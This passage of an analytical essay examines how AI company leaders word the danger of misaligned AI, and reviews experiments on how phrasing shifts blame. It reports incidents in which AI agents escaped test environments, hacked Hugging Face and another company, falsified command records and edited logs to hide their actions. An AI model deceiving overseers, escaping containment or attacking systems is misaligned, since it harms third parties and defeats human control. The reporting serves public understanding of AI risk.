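In June he also rejected what he said was a popular idea in the industry, that AI needed "better marketing". He wrote that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that he considered it his duty to be open about them. This is some evidence that he did not choose milder terms in June to reassure the public. A skeptic could answer that the head of a company gains from appearing candid, whatever words he uses.

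By September, Amodei had renamed the danger "losing control of AI systems" and moved it to the top of his list of AI's serious risks, ahead of misuse and economic disruption. The new phrase is plainer than "autonomy risks", but it still leaves out how people would lose control. A few paragraphs later, he explained that AI's growing ability to build its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He also used "misalignment" again, comparing the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, which he called a "fanatically devoted collective", with a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned.

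In January, Amodei defined "doomerism" and criticized other people for it. In the same September essay, he put the word in quotation marks and listed it, with hype and regulatory capture, among the things people accuse Anthropic of. His January definition had not stopped critics from using the word more loosely against the company.

His position on the speed of AI development had changed too. In January he wrote that stopping AI or "even substantially slowing" it was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on, though he saw a path to "a slight moderation". In September he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He attributed the change to two later developments, AI's faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He also defended his earlier doubts about a pause, writing that studying the risks on the models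 of 2023 would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria.

For these reasons, the September wording probably reflects a real change in how urgent he thought the danger was. He was even blunter in an interview that month. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Lying implies intent, so this is a more serious charge than using euphemisms. In January he had written that those closest to the technology should "simply tell the truth", and that he had always tried to. Given both remarks, he seems to mean that other companies lied.

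### The builders' choices

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios had described a debate about whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems, an idea with some supporters inside Anthropic. Amodei replied on X on November 25 that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI systems and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do".

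People do the surrendering in that phrase, as they do in the post OpenAI's leaders published five days later. But free will is an odd thing to surrender, and the report, as Castro describes it, concerned something narrower. Someone could reject the surrender of free will and still want an AI to set interest rates. Amodei partly addressed the narrower question by adding that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". That condition would rule out a seizure of power but would still let a parliament vote to delegate decisions to an AI.

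On November 30 Amodei published a sequel to his September essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for an upcoming model to improve security. Amodei also set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving itself. In the sentence Lotz picks out as central, Amodei wrote that how dangerous AI is depends heavily on "the choices made by the people who build it" and on how societies govern it.

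In January, Amodei had written of the country of geniuses materializing, without mentioning who built it, and had called the creation of powerful AI "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. In his later wording, he mentioned the builders. This answers critics' objection that the word "rogue" lets a company blame its product. He also wrote that AI companies should be legally responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care.

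Amodei was also more reassuring, writing that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position, because Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI while setting a good example makes sense only if careful work can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz granted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

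A convenient belief can still be true, but Amodei's wording fits some dangers better than others. To illustrate his point about choices, he wrote that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. That describes misuse well, because a developer can test a safeguard and repair it. It describes misaligned AI less well. Amodei himself had argued in January that training probably contains a vast number of traps, some of which may become evident only "when it is too late", so developers could make every choice that looked right to them and still produce a system with aims they never intended. In the pessimistic scenario that Anthropic described in 2023, the only choice that would keep the risk small is not to build the most advanced systems.

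## The wording of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Musk's company

Several of Amodei's rivals responded within days to his September call for a slower pace. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" the same day, Berkowitz reported. Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Holmes writes in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* that Microsoft's leaders made similar calls, while Mark Zuckerberg showed "subtle disagreement".

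Neither of the two quoted replies mentions a danger. Amodei's essay contained a forecast about a swarm of agents, a demand that companies slow down, and proposals for evaluators and governments. Hassabis's word "direction" suggests that he was endorsing the proposals, but Musk could have been referring to any part of the essay. A reader has to look at these executives' other statements to learn what they think AI might do.

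### Google DeepMind: "bad actors" and "guardrails"

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalled both remarks when he interviewed Hassabis again for TIME. In this comparison, AI is an inert material that does harm only when careless researchers mishandle it.

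By 2025 Hassabis was warning of two dangers together. He told Perrigo that "would-be bad actors" could turn the technology to harmful ends, and that there was also "AGI risk itself", which comes from the technology as it grows more autonomous. He had raised both with Axios (2025) that February, and he raised them again in June with CNN, in an interview carried by the California broadcaster KION. Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* reports that he repeated them on Bloomberg Television early in 2026, and Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril should we lose control of AI* reports that he did so at an AI summit in India.

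This habit separates misuse from misaligned AI, which Altman failed to do at the 2023 Senate hearing. But Hassabis describes misuse much more concretely than misaligned AI. Misuse has a culprit with a motive, and he has said that the bad actors could be anyone from individuals to "rogue nations". For the other danger he uses labels such as "AGI risk itself" or "the technical risk of AI itself", which Windows Central quotes from another interview. "Technical risk" is a vague term that could also refer to an ordinary equipment failure, such as an overheating data center.

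His clearest description of misaligned AI came in the Bloomberg interview, where he said that more independent systems would have more potential for "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them". This wording presents the AI as the one acting. "Maybe" is an odd hedge, since the designers presumably know what they intended.

Hassabis also tends to leave out who is making AI more autonomous. "Powerful agentic systems are going to be built, because they'll be more useful," he told Axios. In the TIME interview, he described growing autonomy as "what's going to happen over the next few years". He acknowledged his own company's role only later in that interview, when Perrigo asked about jobs: "We're building agent systems because they'll be more useful." He was speaking live, so his wording is weak evidence of any intent to hide Google's part.

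Hassabis usually calls the remedy "guardrails". A road guardrail is designed to stop a driver who has drifted off course, not one who is trying to get through, so the word suits an AI that makes mistakes better than one that works against its restrictions. Hassabis seems to have noticed this, because he told Perrigo that the guardrails must be "not movable by very highly capable systems". At an Axios event in December 2025, he said there was a "non-zero" chance that an advanced system could "jump the guardrail".

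Summaries of his views often leave out that point. Shibu (2025), in *The CEO of Google's AI Initiative Is Worried About 2 Things*, lists "a lack of guardrails" as one of the CEO's main concerns. That phrase makes the danger sound like missing equipment, although the article also mentions keeping autonomous models in check.

The word "guardrails" also covers protections against misuse by people. In August 2026 the Associated Press reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had run tests with some guardrails "to prevent misuse" turned off, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). A company that promises better guardrails might therefore mean either that its chatbot will refuse to help criminals or that its own agents will be less able to escape human control.

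When interviewers have asked for details, Hassabis has tended to give examples of misuse. Asked by Perrigo for the worst case, he named the two categories. When Perrigo objected that this wasn't a worst-case scenario, Hassabis described "harmful use-cases being done with these systems", such as people finding toxins instead of cures. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reported that he illustrated "catastrophic outcomes" at the December event with cyberattacks on energy and water systems. Such examples are easy to picture, and before the summer of 2026 he could point to few real attacks by AI agents acting on their own. But people who remember the examples better than the categories will mostly worry about criminals.

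Perrigo also asked whether AI systems were likely to seek power, deceive people and escape their control. Hassabis answered that the risks were unknown, and that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were on both sides. He thought the truth was probably "somewhere in the middle". Disagreement among experts is a good reason to be unsure, but it doesn't mean that the truth lies halfway between them. He then said, more carefully, that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk but that it was still "significant". Perrigo had asked about AI systems deceiving people and escaping, but Hassabis talked about how easy or hard people might find it to "keep control of" them.

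### Hassabis in 2026

Hassabis set out his position at length in the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Constantin (2026) covered the essay in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* on July 14, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Hassabis began the essay with the threats that AI poses to cybersecurity and added that nuclear and biological threats might follow. He didn't use the phrase "bad actors" anywhere in the essay. He wrote that "on the horizon" people would need "robust safeguards to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", meaning systems that help to build better versions of themselves. In this sentence, people keep or lose control, while the AI has abilities but doesn't do anything with them.

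He was more concrete when he proposed tests, saying evaluators could look for "attempts to bypass safety guardrails or signs of deception" in AI agents. The attack that OpenAI disclosed the following week involved both. OpenAI's safety framework also describes what an AI might do most plainly in its technical provisions.

A new American standards body would run the tests. It would be modeled on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body's work could also include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Hassabis didn't specify who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary. Constantin's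 summary says the body would be able "to slow the industry if needed", which suggests more power than "coordinating" does, because coordination depends on the companies' cooperation.

When Hassabis backed Amodei's direction in September, he was largely repeating a position he had published two months earlier, so his reply is poor evidence that the summer's incidents had changed his mind.

In October the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (roughly, "From 'three to five years' to 'two to three'"), reported on a Wall Street Journal interview with Hassabis. He argued that lawmakers who rush to regulate a technology before they understand it will almost certainly get it wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. His emphasis had moved from the danger of too little oversight to the danger of bad laws, though this isn't a clear reversal of the July essay,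 in which mandatory testing was to come only after a voluntary trial had worked.

His forecasts changed much more than his vocabulary did. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By June 2026 he was saying three to five years, and by October two to three. Readers who compare only his wording would miss that his calm phrases about guardrails and control came to describe a danger he expected much sooner.

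### Microsoft: containing a wave, then a mind

Mustafa Suleyman calls keeping AI within limits "containment". In his 2024 TED talk he wanted "to contain this wave", meaning a technology spreading through society. Quartz quotes him as saying there had been "very, very few downsides" to AI in the previous two or three years, although he also urged the industry to find the courage to consider dark scenarios.

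By September 2026 Suleyman was writing about containing the AI systems themselves. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, published four days after Amodei's essay, he called it "an immense challenge" to control something more intelligent than all of humanity (Suleyman, 2026). "Containment" is more revealing than "guardrails" because it implies something that would get out if it could. Engineers also use the word in a more routine sense. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, announced in August that it was writing a paper on "best practices for containment" in such tests.

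Model welfare is the idea that developers should protect an AI system's interests in case it has any. Suleyman criticized Anthropic, which trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic writes there that it isn't sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count morally. Suleyman called this circular, because Claude learns to express uncertainty about its moral status and people then treat that uncertainty as evidence. He also argued that consciousness probably depends on biology, since it likely evolved to help living things survive, and AI models have no bodies to keep alive.

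Only his argument about control concerns misaligned AI, and its language is hard to reconcile with his opening. He began by calling AI systems "sequence completion engines, internally hollow", with no "underlying motivations". Later he described how the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their commands and edited their logs "to cover their tracks". Coordinating agents found others running out of computing budget and gave them experiments that would help the group. One agent was to proceed only if it accepted what the agents called "permadeath". He wrote that together they could "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice".

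Covering one's tracks implies a purpose, so it seems strange in something without motivations. The two passages are compatible if Suleyman meant that the agents have no felt desires and used the verbs only to describe their behavior. But someone who read only the first paragraph wouldn't expect a hollow engine to do any of this. He also wrote that the agents hacked "to steal secrets", which is stronger than METR's finding that most of them seemed to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. Two sentences later, he gave roughly the same explanation as METR.

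Suleyman then asked readers to imagine the same agents believing that they had feelings and rights, and that their makers had unfairly imprisoned them. The Hugging Face case suggests that agents can escape without such a belief, but it can't show how much worse the belief would make them.

Anthropic's research gives him somewhat better support. The cheating experiment that Amodei described in January suggests that a model's conclusions about itself can affect its behavior. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model that learned it might have interests would become rebellious, or easier to work with because it expected fair treatment.

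Suleyman also returned to the species metaphor in the essay. If developers follow Anthropic's approach, he wrote, "We will have created a synthetic species with unprecedented intelligence and capability". In 2024 he had recommended "digital species" as a way to understand existing AI, but in the 2026 essay he used "synthetic species" for something developers might create by training AI badly.

His advice about how to picture AI has therefore reversed. In the TED talk he thought the word "tool" no longer fitted, but the essay describes AI systems as designed to follow instructions and accomplish goals that people set, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "tool". He offered both descriptions as ways to keep AI under human control. He was never fully committed to the talk's metaphor and had largely withdrawn it by the end.

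Suleyman's new description is partly a demand. After calling AI systems hollow and without feelings, he wrote that "that is how they must remain". The warning makes sense only if developers could at least make AI behave as though it had feelings, and the essay's subtitle states that they must not.

By December Suleyman had made this a company position. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures and that he would oppose them as long as he held his job. "Harder to control" is the reporter's paraphrase, so it doesn't show that Suleyman had softened his view since his September essay. In that essay he used "much harder" but also wrote, more strongly, that controlling an AI that believed it had rights "may well be impossible".

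Suleyman identified the people responsible more clearly than most executives do. He said the AI might escape because of a training decision by developers he named. They work for a competitor, which probably made them easier to name.

### Meta: "misconfiguration"

Meta's leaders have been less willing to join warnings about AI. None of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, and Zuckerberg is the only dissenter Holmes mentions from September. Alexandr Wang was much blunter in late 2026, when he doubted that humanity could keep control alongside a superintelligence. He attributed the danger to a gap in ability, as OpenAI's leaders did in their November post. Since Wang and Zuckerberg have different jobs, the contrast between them doesn't establish that Meta's position had changed.

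On August 5, 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company during a test of hacking abilities. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, which ran the test, had inadvertently given the model internet access. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta said the incident was similar to those other companies had reported.

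Meta's sentence is clearer than Altman's "we had a significant security incident" because it makes the model the subject of an active verb. It includes the model's use of a flaw in somebody's service, but leaves out whether the model got in and what harm it did there. Reuters cited a report by The Information that the model had breached an unidentified company's systems and altered its internal environment. The same report identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta promoted as its most capable model for practical coding and agent tasks.

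"Misconfiguration" explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it then attacked anyone. Because Meta put the contractor's mistake first, a hurried reader could take the whole event for a setup error. Meta did not state the cause of the attack itself, which was defensible on August 5 because the company was still investigating.

Irregular's wording was even milder. Its spokesperson called the episode a "test-environment issue", which mentions neither a model nor a victim. A day before Meta's disclosure, the AI Security Institute had been more direct about an incident in its own tests, which it had at least begun to investigate. It announced that agents had "engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations".

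News reports made the model sound more independent than Meta had. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News said in its first sentence that the model had accessed the internet "on its own", and linked the case to others of AI "going rogue". The misconfiguration had given the model its access. Reuters contrasted this with OpenAI's case, in which an agent found and exploited an unknown flaw to get online. Both stories also attributed the word "hacked" to Meta, but it doesn't appear in the statement they quoted. The Associated Press used gentler wording in September, when a report by Alex Veiga described Meta's model as "finding ways around another company's digital security".

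### Musk: "more dangerous than nukes"

On September 13, the day after he endorsed Amodei's call, Musk wrote that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time". TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reports that he pointed to his 2014 post: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes."

The old post predates Musk's present company by nine years, so, like Altman's first essay, it is evidence only of what its author thought. Musk gives the size of the harm, hedged with "potentially", but not its cause. Nuclear weapons don't choose their targets, so the comparison fits misuse better than misaligned AI. "Careful" also suggests something that people handle, like the dangerous material in Hassabis's 2022 remark. Readers who associate Musk with stories about machines that turn on people may read such a story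 into these two sentences.

"Dario is right" is harder to assess because its meaning depends entirely on Amodei's essay. Musk may have agreed with the forecast that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to seize the internet, or only that companies should slow down, possibly because he was worried about hackers. He made no commitment on behalf of his company. Altman was more specific, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give outside evaluators the kind of access Amodei had proposed.

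Berkowitz noted that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data center capacity. That gives Musk a reason to be agreeable in public, but a real slowdown might also reduce what Anthropic needs to buy from him. He also runs a competing AI company, which could catch up if the leaders slowed down and it didn't. Because these interests conflict, his endorsement is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

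His reminder about 2014 rebuts any suspicion that he joined the cause late. But an alarm doesn't specify what is wrong, and neither does the 2014 post.

### The four companies compared

The table shows who acts and what causes the harm in each of the main statements. The statements range from three-word posts to long essays, so the table can't be used to rank the speakers by how worried they are. In this small selection, only statements from 2026 describe AI systems as the ones acting. The summer's attacks probably explain some of this, because Meta and Suleyman were describing things that agents had already done. But some months earlier, Hassabis had spoken of systems "doing things" nobody intended.

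| Company | Date and speaker | Wording | Who acts | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | November 2022, Hassabis | "holding dangerous material" | Researchers | Carelessness |
| Google DeepMind | 2025, Hassabis | "bad actors" and "AGI risk itself" | People in the first phrase, nobody in the second | Misuse, and the technology's growing autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | Early 2026, Hassabis | "doing things that maybe we didn't intend" | AI systems | Behavior their designers didn't intend |
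| Google DeepMind | July 2026, Hassabis | "maintain control" | People | Self-improving systems that are hard to control |
| Google DeepMind | September 2026, Hassabis | "direction is correct" | Nobody | Unstated |
| Microsoft | January 2024, Nadella | "unintended consequences" | Nobody | Unstated |
| Microsoft | April 2024, Suleyman | "contain this wave" | People, who do the containing | Unstated |
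| Microsoft | September 2026, Suleyman | "coordinate, deceive, escape" | AI agents | Pursuit of a high test score |
| Microsoft | December 2026, Suleyman | "harder to control" (paraphrase) | Developers | Training that gives weight to the AI's welfare |
| Meta | August 2026, company statement | "exploited a security vulnerability" | The model | Unstated, though a contractor's error gave it access |
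| Meta | Late 2026, Wang | "1000x smarter and more capable" | People, who lose control | Too large a gap in ability |
| Musk's company | 2014, Musk, before he founded it | "more dangerous than nukes" | Nobody | Unstated |
| Musk's company | September 12, 2026, Musk | "Dario is right" | Nobody | Unstated |
| Musk's company | September 13, 2026, Musk | "sounding the alarm" | Musk | Unstated |

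## Whether the wording matters to listeners, and which wording is fairer

Meta's statement about its model's attack describes an AI doing something, while Altman's post about OpenAI's "security incident" doesn't. That difference matters in public debate only if ordinary listeners respond to it. Psychologists have tested similar differences, mostly in descriptions of accidents and other human acts. No published experiment appears to compare executives' own phrases, such as "rogue AI" and "loss of control", as names for the same danger, so the evidence comes from related cases, some much closer than others.

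### Who toppled the candle

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, had 236 Stanford students read about an accidental restaurant fire. In one version, a diner called Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle", while in the other "the candle toppled". Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and described the same damage. The students rated her blame from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the $1,500 bill she should pay. Those who read that she had toppled the candle blamed her more and charged her 36 percent more.

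People might charge her more only because they blame her more, so the researchers tested the payment separately from blame. They told another 179 students that an independent panel had already rated Mrs. Smith's blame as low, medium or high. The average payment rose from $426 after a low rating to $974 after a high one. The wording had a smaller effect, but still made a difference of about $153.

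The researchers chose an event that people could see for themselves, the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. They recruited 589 people online, who read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore". Nearly two thirds of them also watched the video. The wording affected people's answers whether or not they had seen the video.

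| Event and judgment | Person as the subject | Thing as the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, blame from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Fire, payment | $935 | $689 |
| Fire after a panel's verdict, payment | $731 | $578 |
| Costume, Timberlake's share of the blame | 39% | 30% |
| Costume, fine for Timberlake | about $89,000 | about $58,000 |

The fines for Timberlake are the least reliable figures, because more than half of the answers were zero, so the averages depend on a minority. The fire result is more reliable. In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated both fire experiments with a large English-speaking sample and got the same results. In Croatian, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment, so the effect may vary in strength between languages.

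Beliefs about blame can also shape wording. In London trial records from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found that 77 percent of cases containing "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict, against 57 percent of those containing "it burned". They noted that people may have used "burned it" when the defendant was more clearly guilty. In a later experiment, reported in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and described it, and those who thought it was intentional were more likely to choose verbs that made the person the actor. An executive who leaves out the actor may likewise be unsure who or what caused the harm.

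These experiments don't test the passive voice, since "the candle toppled" is active. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) studied the passive in more than 22,000 forum posts. They found that writers' use of it about themselves varied with readers' verdicts, but this correlation can't establish cause.

Each side of the dispute over AI can also cite the finding against the other's wording, since "security incident" leaves out the model and "rogue AI" leaves out the company. "The model broke into Hugging Face" leaves out what OpenAI did, just as the mild version of the fire story makes a thing the subject and leaves out the person who moved it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because people who blamed Timberlake less mostly blamed chance instead, whereas listeners who hear that a model broke in can blame the model.

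### Milder words for the same act

A sentence can name who did something and still make the act sound milder. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues tested the effect of such wording in four studies with 1,906 US residents, which Kara-Yakoubian (2021) describes in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*. In one example, participants read that Emily worked at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse", then rated how far they agreed with what she was doing. Participants judged actions more favorably when the description used the milder term.

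Participants also considered both kinds of description largely honest and easy to tell apart from lies. They rated people who used such terms as much more moral and trustworthy than liars. A speaker who softens an account can therefore achieve much of what a lie would, with less risk to their reputation.

The choice of words still mattered when the researchers supplied more facts about the action, but it mattered less. If the same is true of AI incidents, a company's first statement has the most influence because the public knows the least then. OpenAI's wording was mildest on the day it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and plainest five weeks later, when other accounts were available.

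Companies' euphemisms can have a similar effect. *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'* reports that euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable to readers in an experiment with six scenarios about corporate responsibility.

These results apply much better to "security incident" than to "loss of control". The participants judged acts, which people can approve or disapprove of, while most executives' warnings are about something that hasn't happened. People who hear a warning have to judge how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and the experiments didn't measure either judgment. Walker also told Kara-Yakoubian that participants had no information about the speaker's possible biases. People who hear Altman or Amodei usually know that he sells AI, and may suspect him of exaggerating or understating the danger.

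### An AI artist and its makers

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and presented it as the creation of an algorithm, though people had written the algorithm, trained it on Renaissance paintings, and selected and printed the result. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used a similar story to find out whom people hold responsible. Some participants read that the picture had sold at a prestigious auction, and others that it had broken copyright law. The paper's statistics imply about 125 participants in the first study and 320 in the second.

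The first study found only a correlation. People who saw the AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility, with an average rating of 4.75 against 3.03 from everyone else. The second study varied the description of the AI. Some participants read about a tool that an artist used, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. Those who read about the AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist.

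This only partly supports the complaint that humanlike language excuses an AI's makers. When the AI was described as an agent, people assigned less responsibility to the artist in the story, who is like a customer running an AI system, and more to the technologist, who is like the company that develops it. But OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test in the Hugging Face case, so the experiment doesn't show whether the word "rogue" would help or hurt the company.

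In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that humanizing AI "leads to problems in assigning responsibility". That is true, but the study was more informative because it showed who gained responsibility and who lost it. Epstein and colleagues also concede that their two stories differed both in what the AI did and in how humanlike the language was. Either difference could have produced the result.

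### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent experiment is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). They analyzed answers from 815 people in the United States, recruited between January and May 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a set of articles. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or of the systems that recommend films and products.

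Each set of explanatory articles had two versions. According to one, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and according to the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read unaltered articles that warned of catastrophe.

The researchers reported Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 37 in favor of an effect means the data would be 37 times as likely if there were an effect as if there were none. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the results on 12 of their 13 measures favored no effect from humanlike wording, and the other was inconclusive. The 12 included fear of losing control to AI and the responsibility people gave to users, developers and the AI itself. For language models alone, though, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

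The warning articles had a much larger effect. People who read them became more pessimistic about AI's impact on society (Bayes factor above 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Some of the change in confidence may come from the questions themselves, which differed before and after the reading and always came in the same order. Even these articles had no clear effect on fear of losing control of AI.

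Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to what a text claims than to its style, but add that small effects could still build up through repeated exposure. The researchers kept the content the same and changed how humanlike the wording was, so their results don't show that "rogue AI" and "loss of control" are interchangeable. "Rogue" adds the claim that an AI has acted against or beyond its instructions. A fair test of executives' terms would give people the same account of an event under different labels, then ask what they thought had happened and who was to blame.

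Other researchers have tested campaign themes rather than terms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

In July and August 2026, a research firm ran focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative in favor of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people. This account of harmful actions by an AI evidently didn't put off either side. But it was one part of a longer narrative, and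 people might have liked a version that called the escape a "security incident" just as much.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which voters supported oversight across several wordings of the questions. Wording may affect opinions about policy less than judgments about who is to blame for a fire.

### The charge of euphemism

Critics of terms that name no actor argue that executives know a plainer description of the danger and use it elsewhere. The companies' own statements are good evidence for this. Altman, for example, described the danger more plainly in his 2015 essay than he did eight years later, when he used the words "quite wrong" before senators. If the results of Walker and colleagues apply here, listeners would accept the milder version and still consider the speaker honest.

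The best-known precedent comes from nuclear strategy. In 1984 Carol Cohn, a college teacher, attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, then spent a year among the civilian experts who worked out how the United States might fight a nuclear war. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes people she liked, who talked calmly about "countervalue attacks" when they meant burning cities. They called human deaths "collateral damage" and hydrogen bombs that released less of their energy as radiation "clean bombs".

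Cohn learned to talk this way too, and the more she did, the less nuclear war frightened her. She could go for days without thinking about the people the weapons would burn. She thought the abstract terms created distance and that mastering them gave her a feeling of control. They also led her to see war only from the position of someone using the weapons. If an expert who set out to resist the language couldn't, an executive who says "autonomy risks" every week may also become less alarmed, and the mild term would then mislead the executive as well as the public.

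Cohn's study is one person's account of one group, with no comparison group that discussed the same subject in plain words. The strategists were talking mainly to one another about attacks their own side might carry out. But AI executives often speak to the public about a harm they say they want to prevent, and a company that only wanted to keep people calm could avoid the subject. Terms that name no actor can also be accurate. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

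Cohn doubted that plainer words would be enough. She thought making planners say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" might make some difference, but she found that their models of war were also abstract. The models counted weapons, so a country could come out "worse off" than the one it had just destroyed because it had fewer missiles left. AI companies could have the same problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework plainly described a model that resists shutdown but set no threshold at which that ability would require the company to act, and a more frightening name for the category would not have supplied one.

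### The charge of exaggeration

Cohn's study also supports the opposite complaint. The strategists described weapons as if they were alive. They said a warhead that destroyed another on its own side committed "fratricide", and the scientists who built the first bombs called them babies. The discussion came to focus on weapons and leave out people. Critics of humanlike language about AI worry about a similar effect.

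Hou and colleagues cite the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, may suggest that the model has experiences and perceives things. Epstein and colleagues quote another critic, who feared that such language could "undermine our ability to hold powerful individuals and groups accountable". They also cite an experiment in which participants shifted responsibility to a self-driving car and found it more permissible for the car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so. This is probably the best evidence that people can shift blame to a machine, but the experiment didn't test whether different descriptions of the same crash change whom people blame.

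In September 2026, investors and commentators also accused Anthropic of serving its own financial interests. After Amodei called for a slower pace, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that this made a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", as Berkowitz reported. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk the company's marketing department and argued that a warning that AI might kill people also advertises how powerful it is. He wrote that Anthropic releases the most capable model it can, publishes reports on how dangerous such models are, and then asks for rules that only a few large companies can afford.

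This argument is cynical, but it could still be right, since a company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes. But it is mostly about policy. If Anthropic wants rules that hurt smaller rivals, "loss of control" would serve it as well as "rogue AI", and probably better in a bill. The motive also doesn't show whether the danger is real, and Trent concedes that swarms of agents that can hack, persist and hide are a real security problem. Existential risk also looks like poor marketing to the general public, because it was the theme that mobilized people least in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, though investors may react differently.

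Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accuses AI leaders of exaggeration but allows that they may be sincere. He points out that in 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, was too dangerous to release. He also doubts that agents will ever have "any volition or malicious designs of their own". Past false alarms are a fair reason to doubt Amodei's forecasts, but not reports of what agents have already done. The point about malice doesn't answer the worry about misalignment, because agents can do harm without malice, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. Sharp himself can imagine agents that escape and scam people for money to keep running.

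Four days before Sharp's essay, Olson (2026) criticized Amodei from the opposite side in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. She argued that if he believed what he said about the danger, he would stop his company's work on AI that builds its own successors. She also mentioned his "tendency to exaggerate", so she and Sharp agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Someone can overstate how soon a danger will arrive and still propose too little to prevent it.

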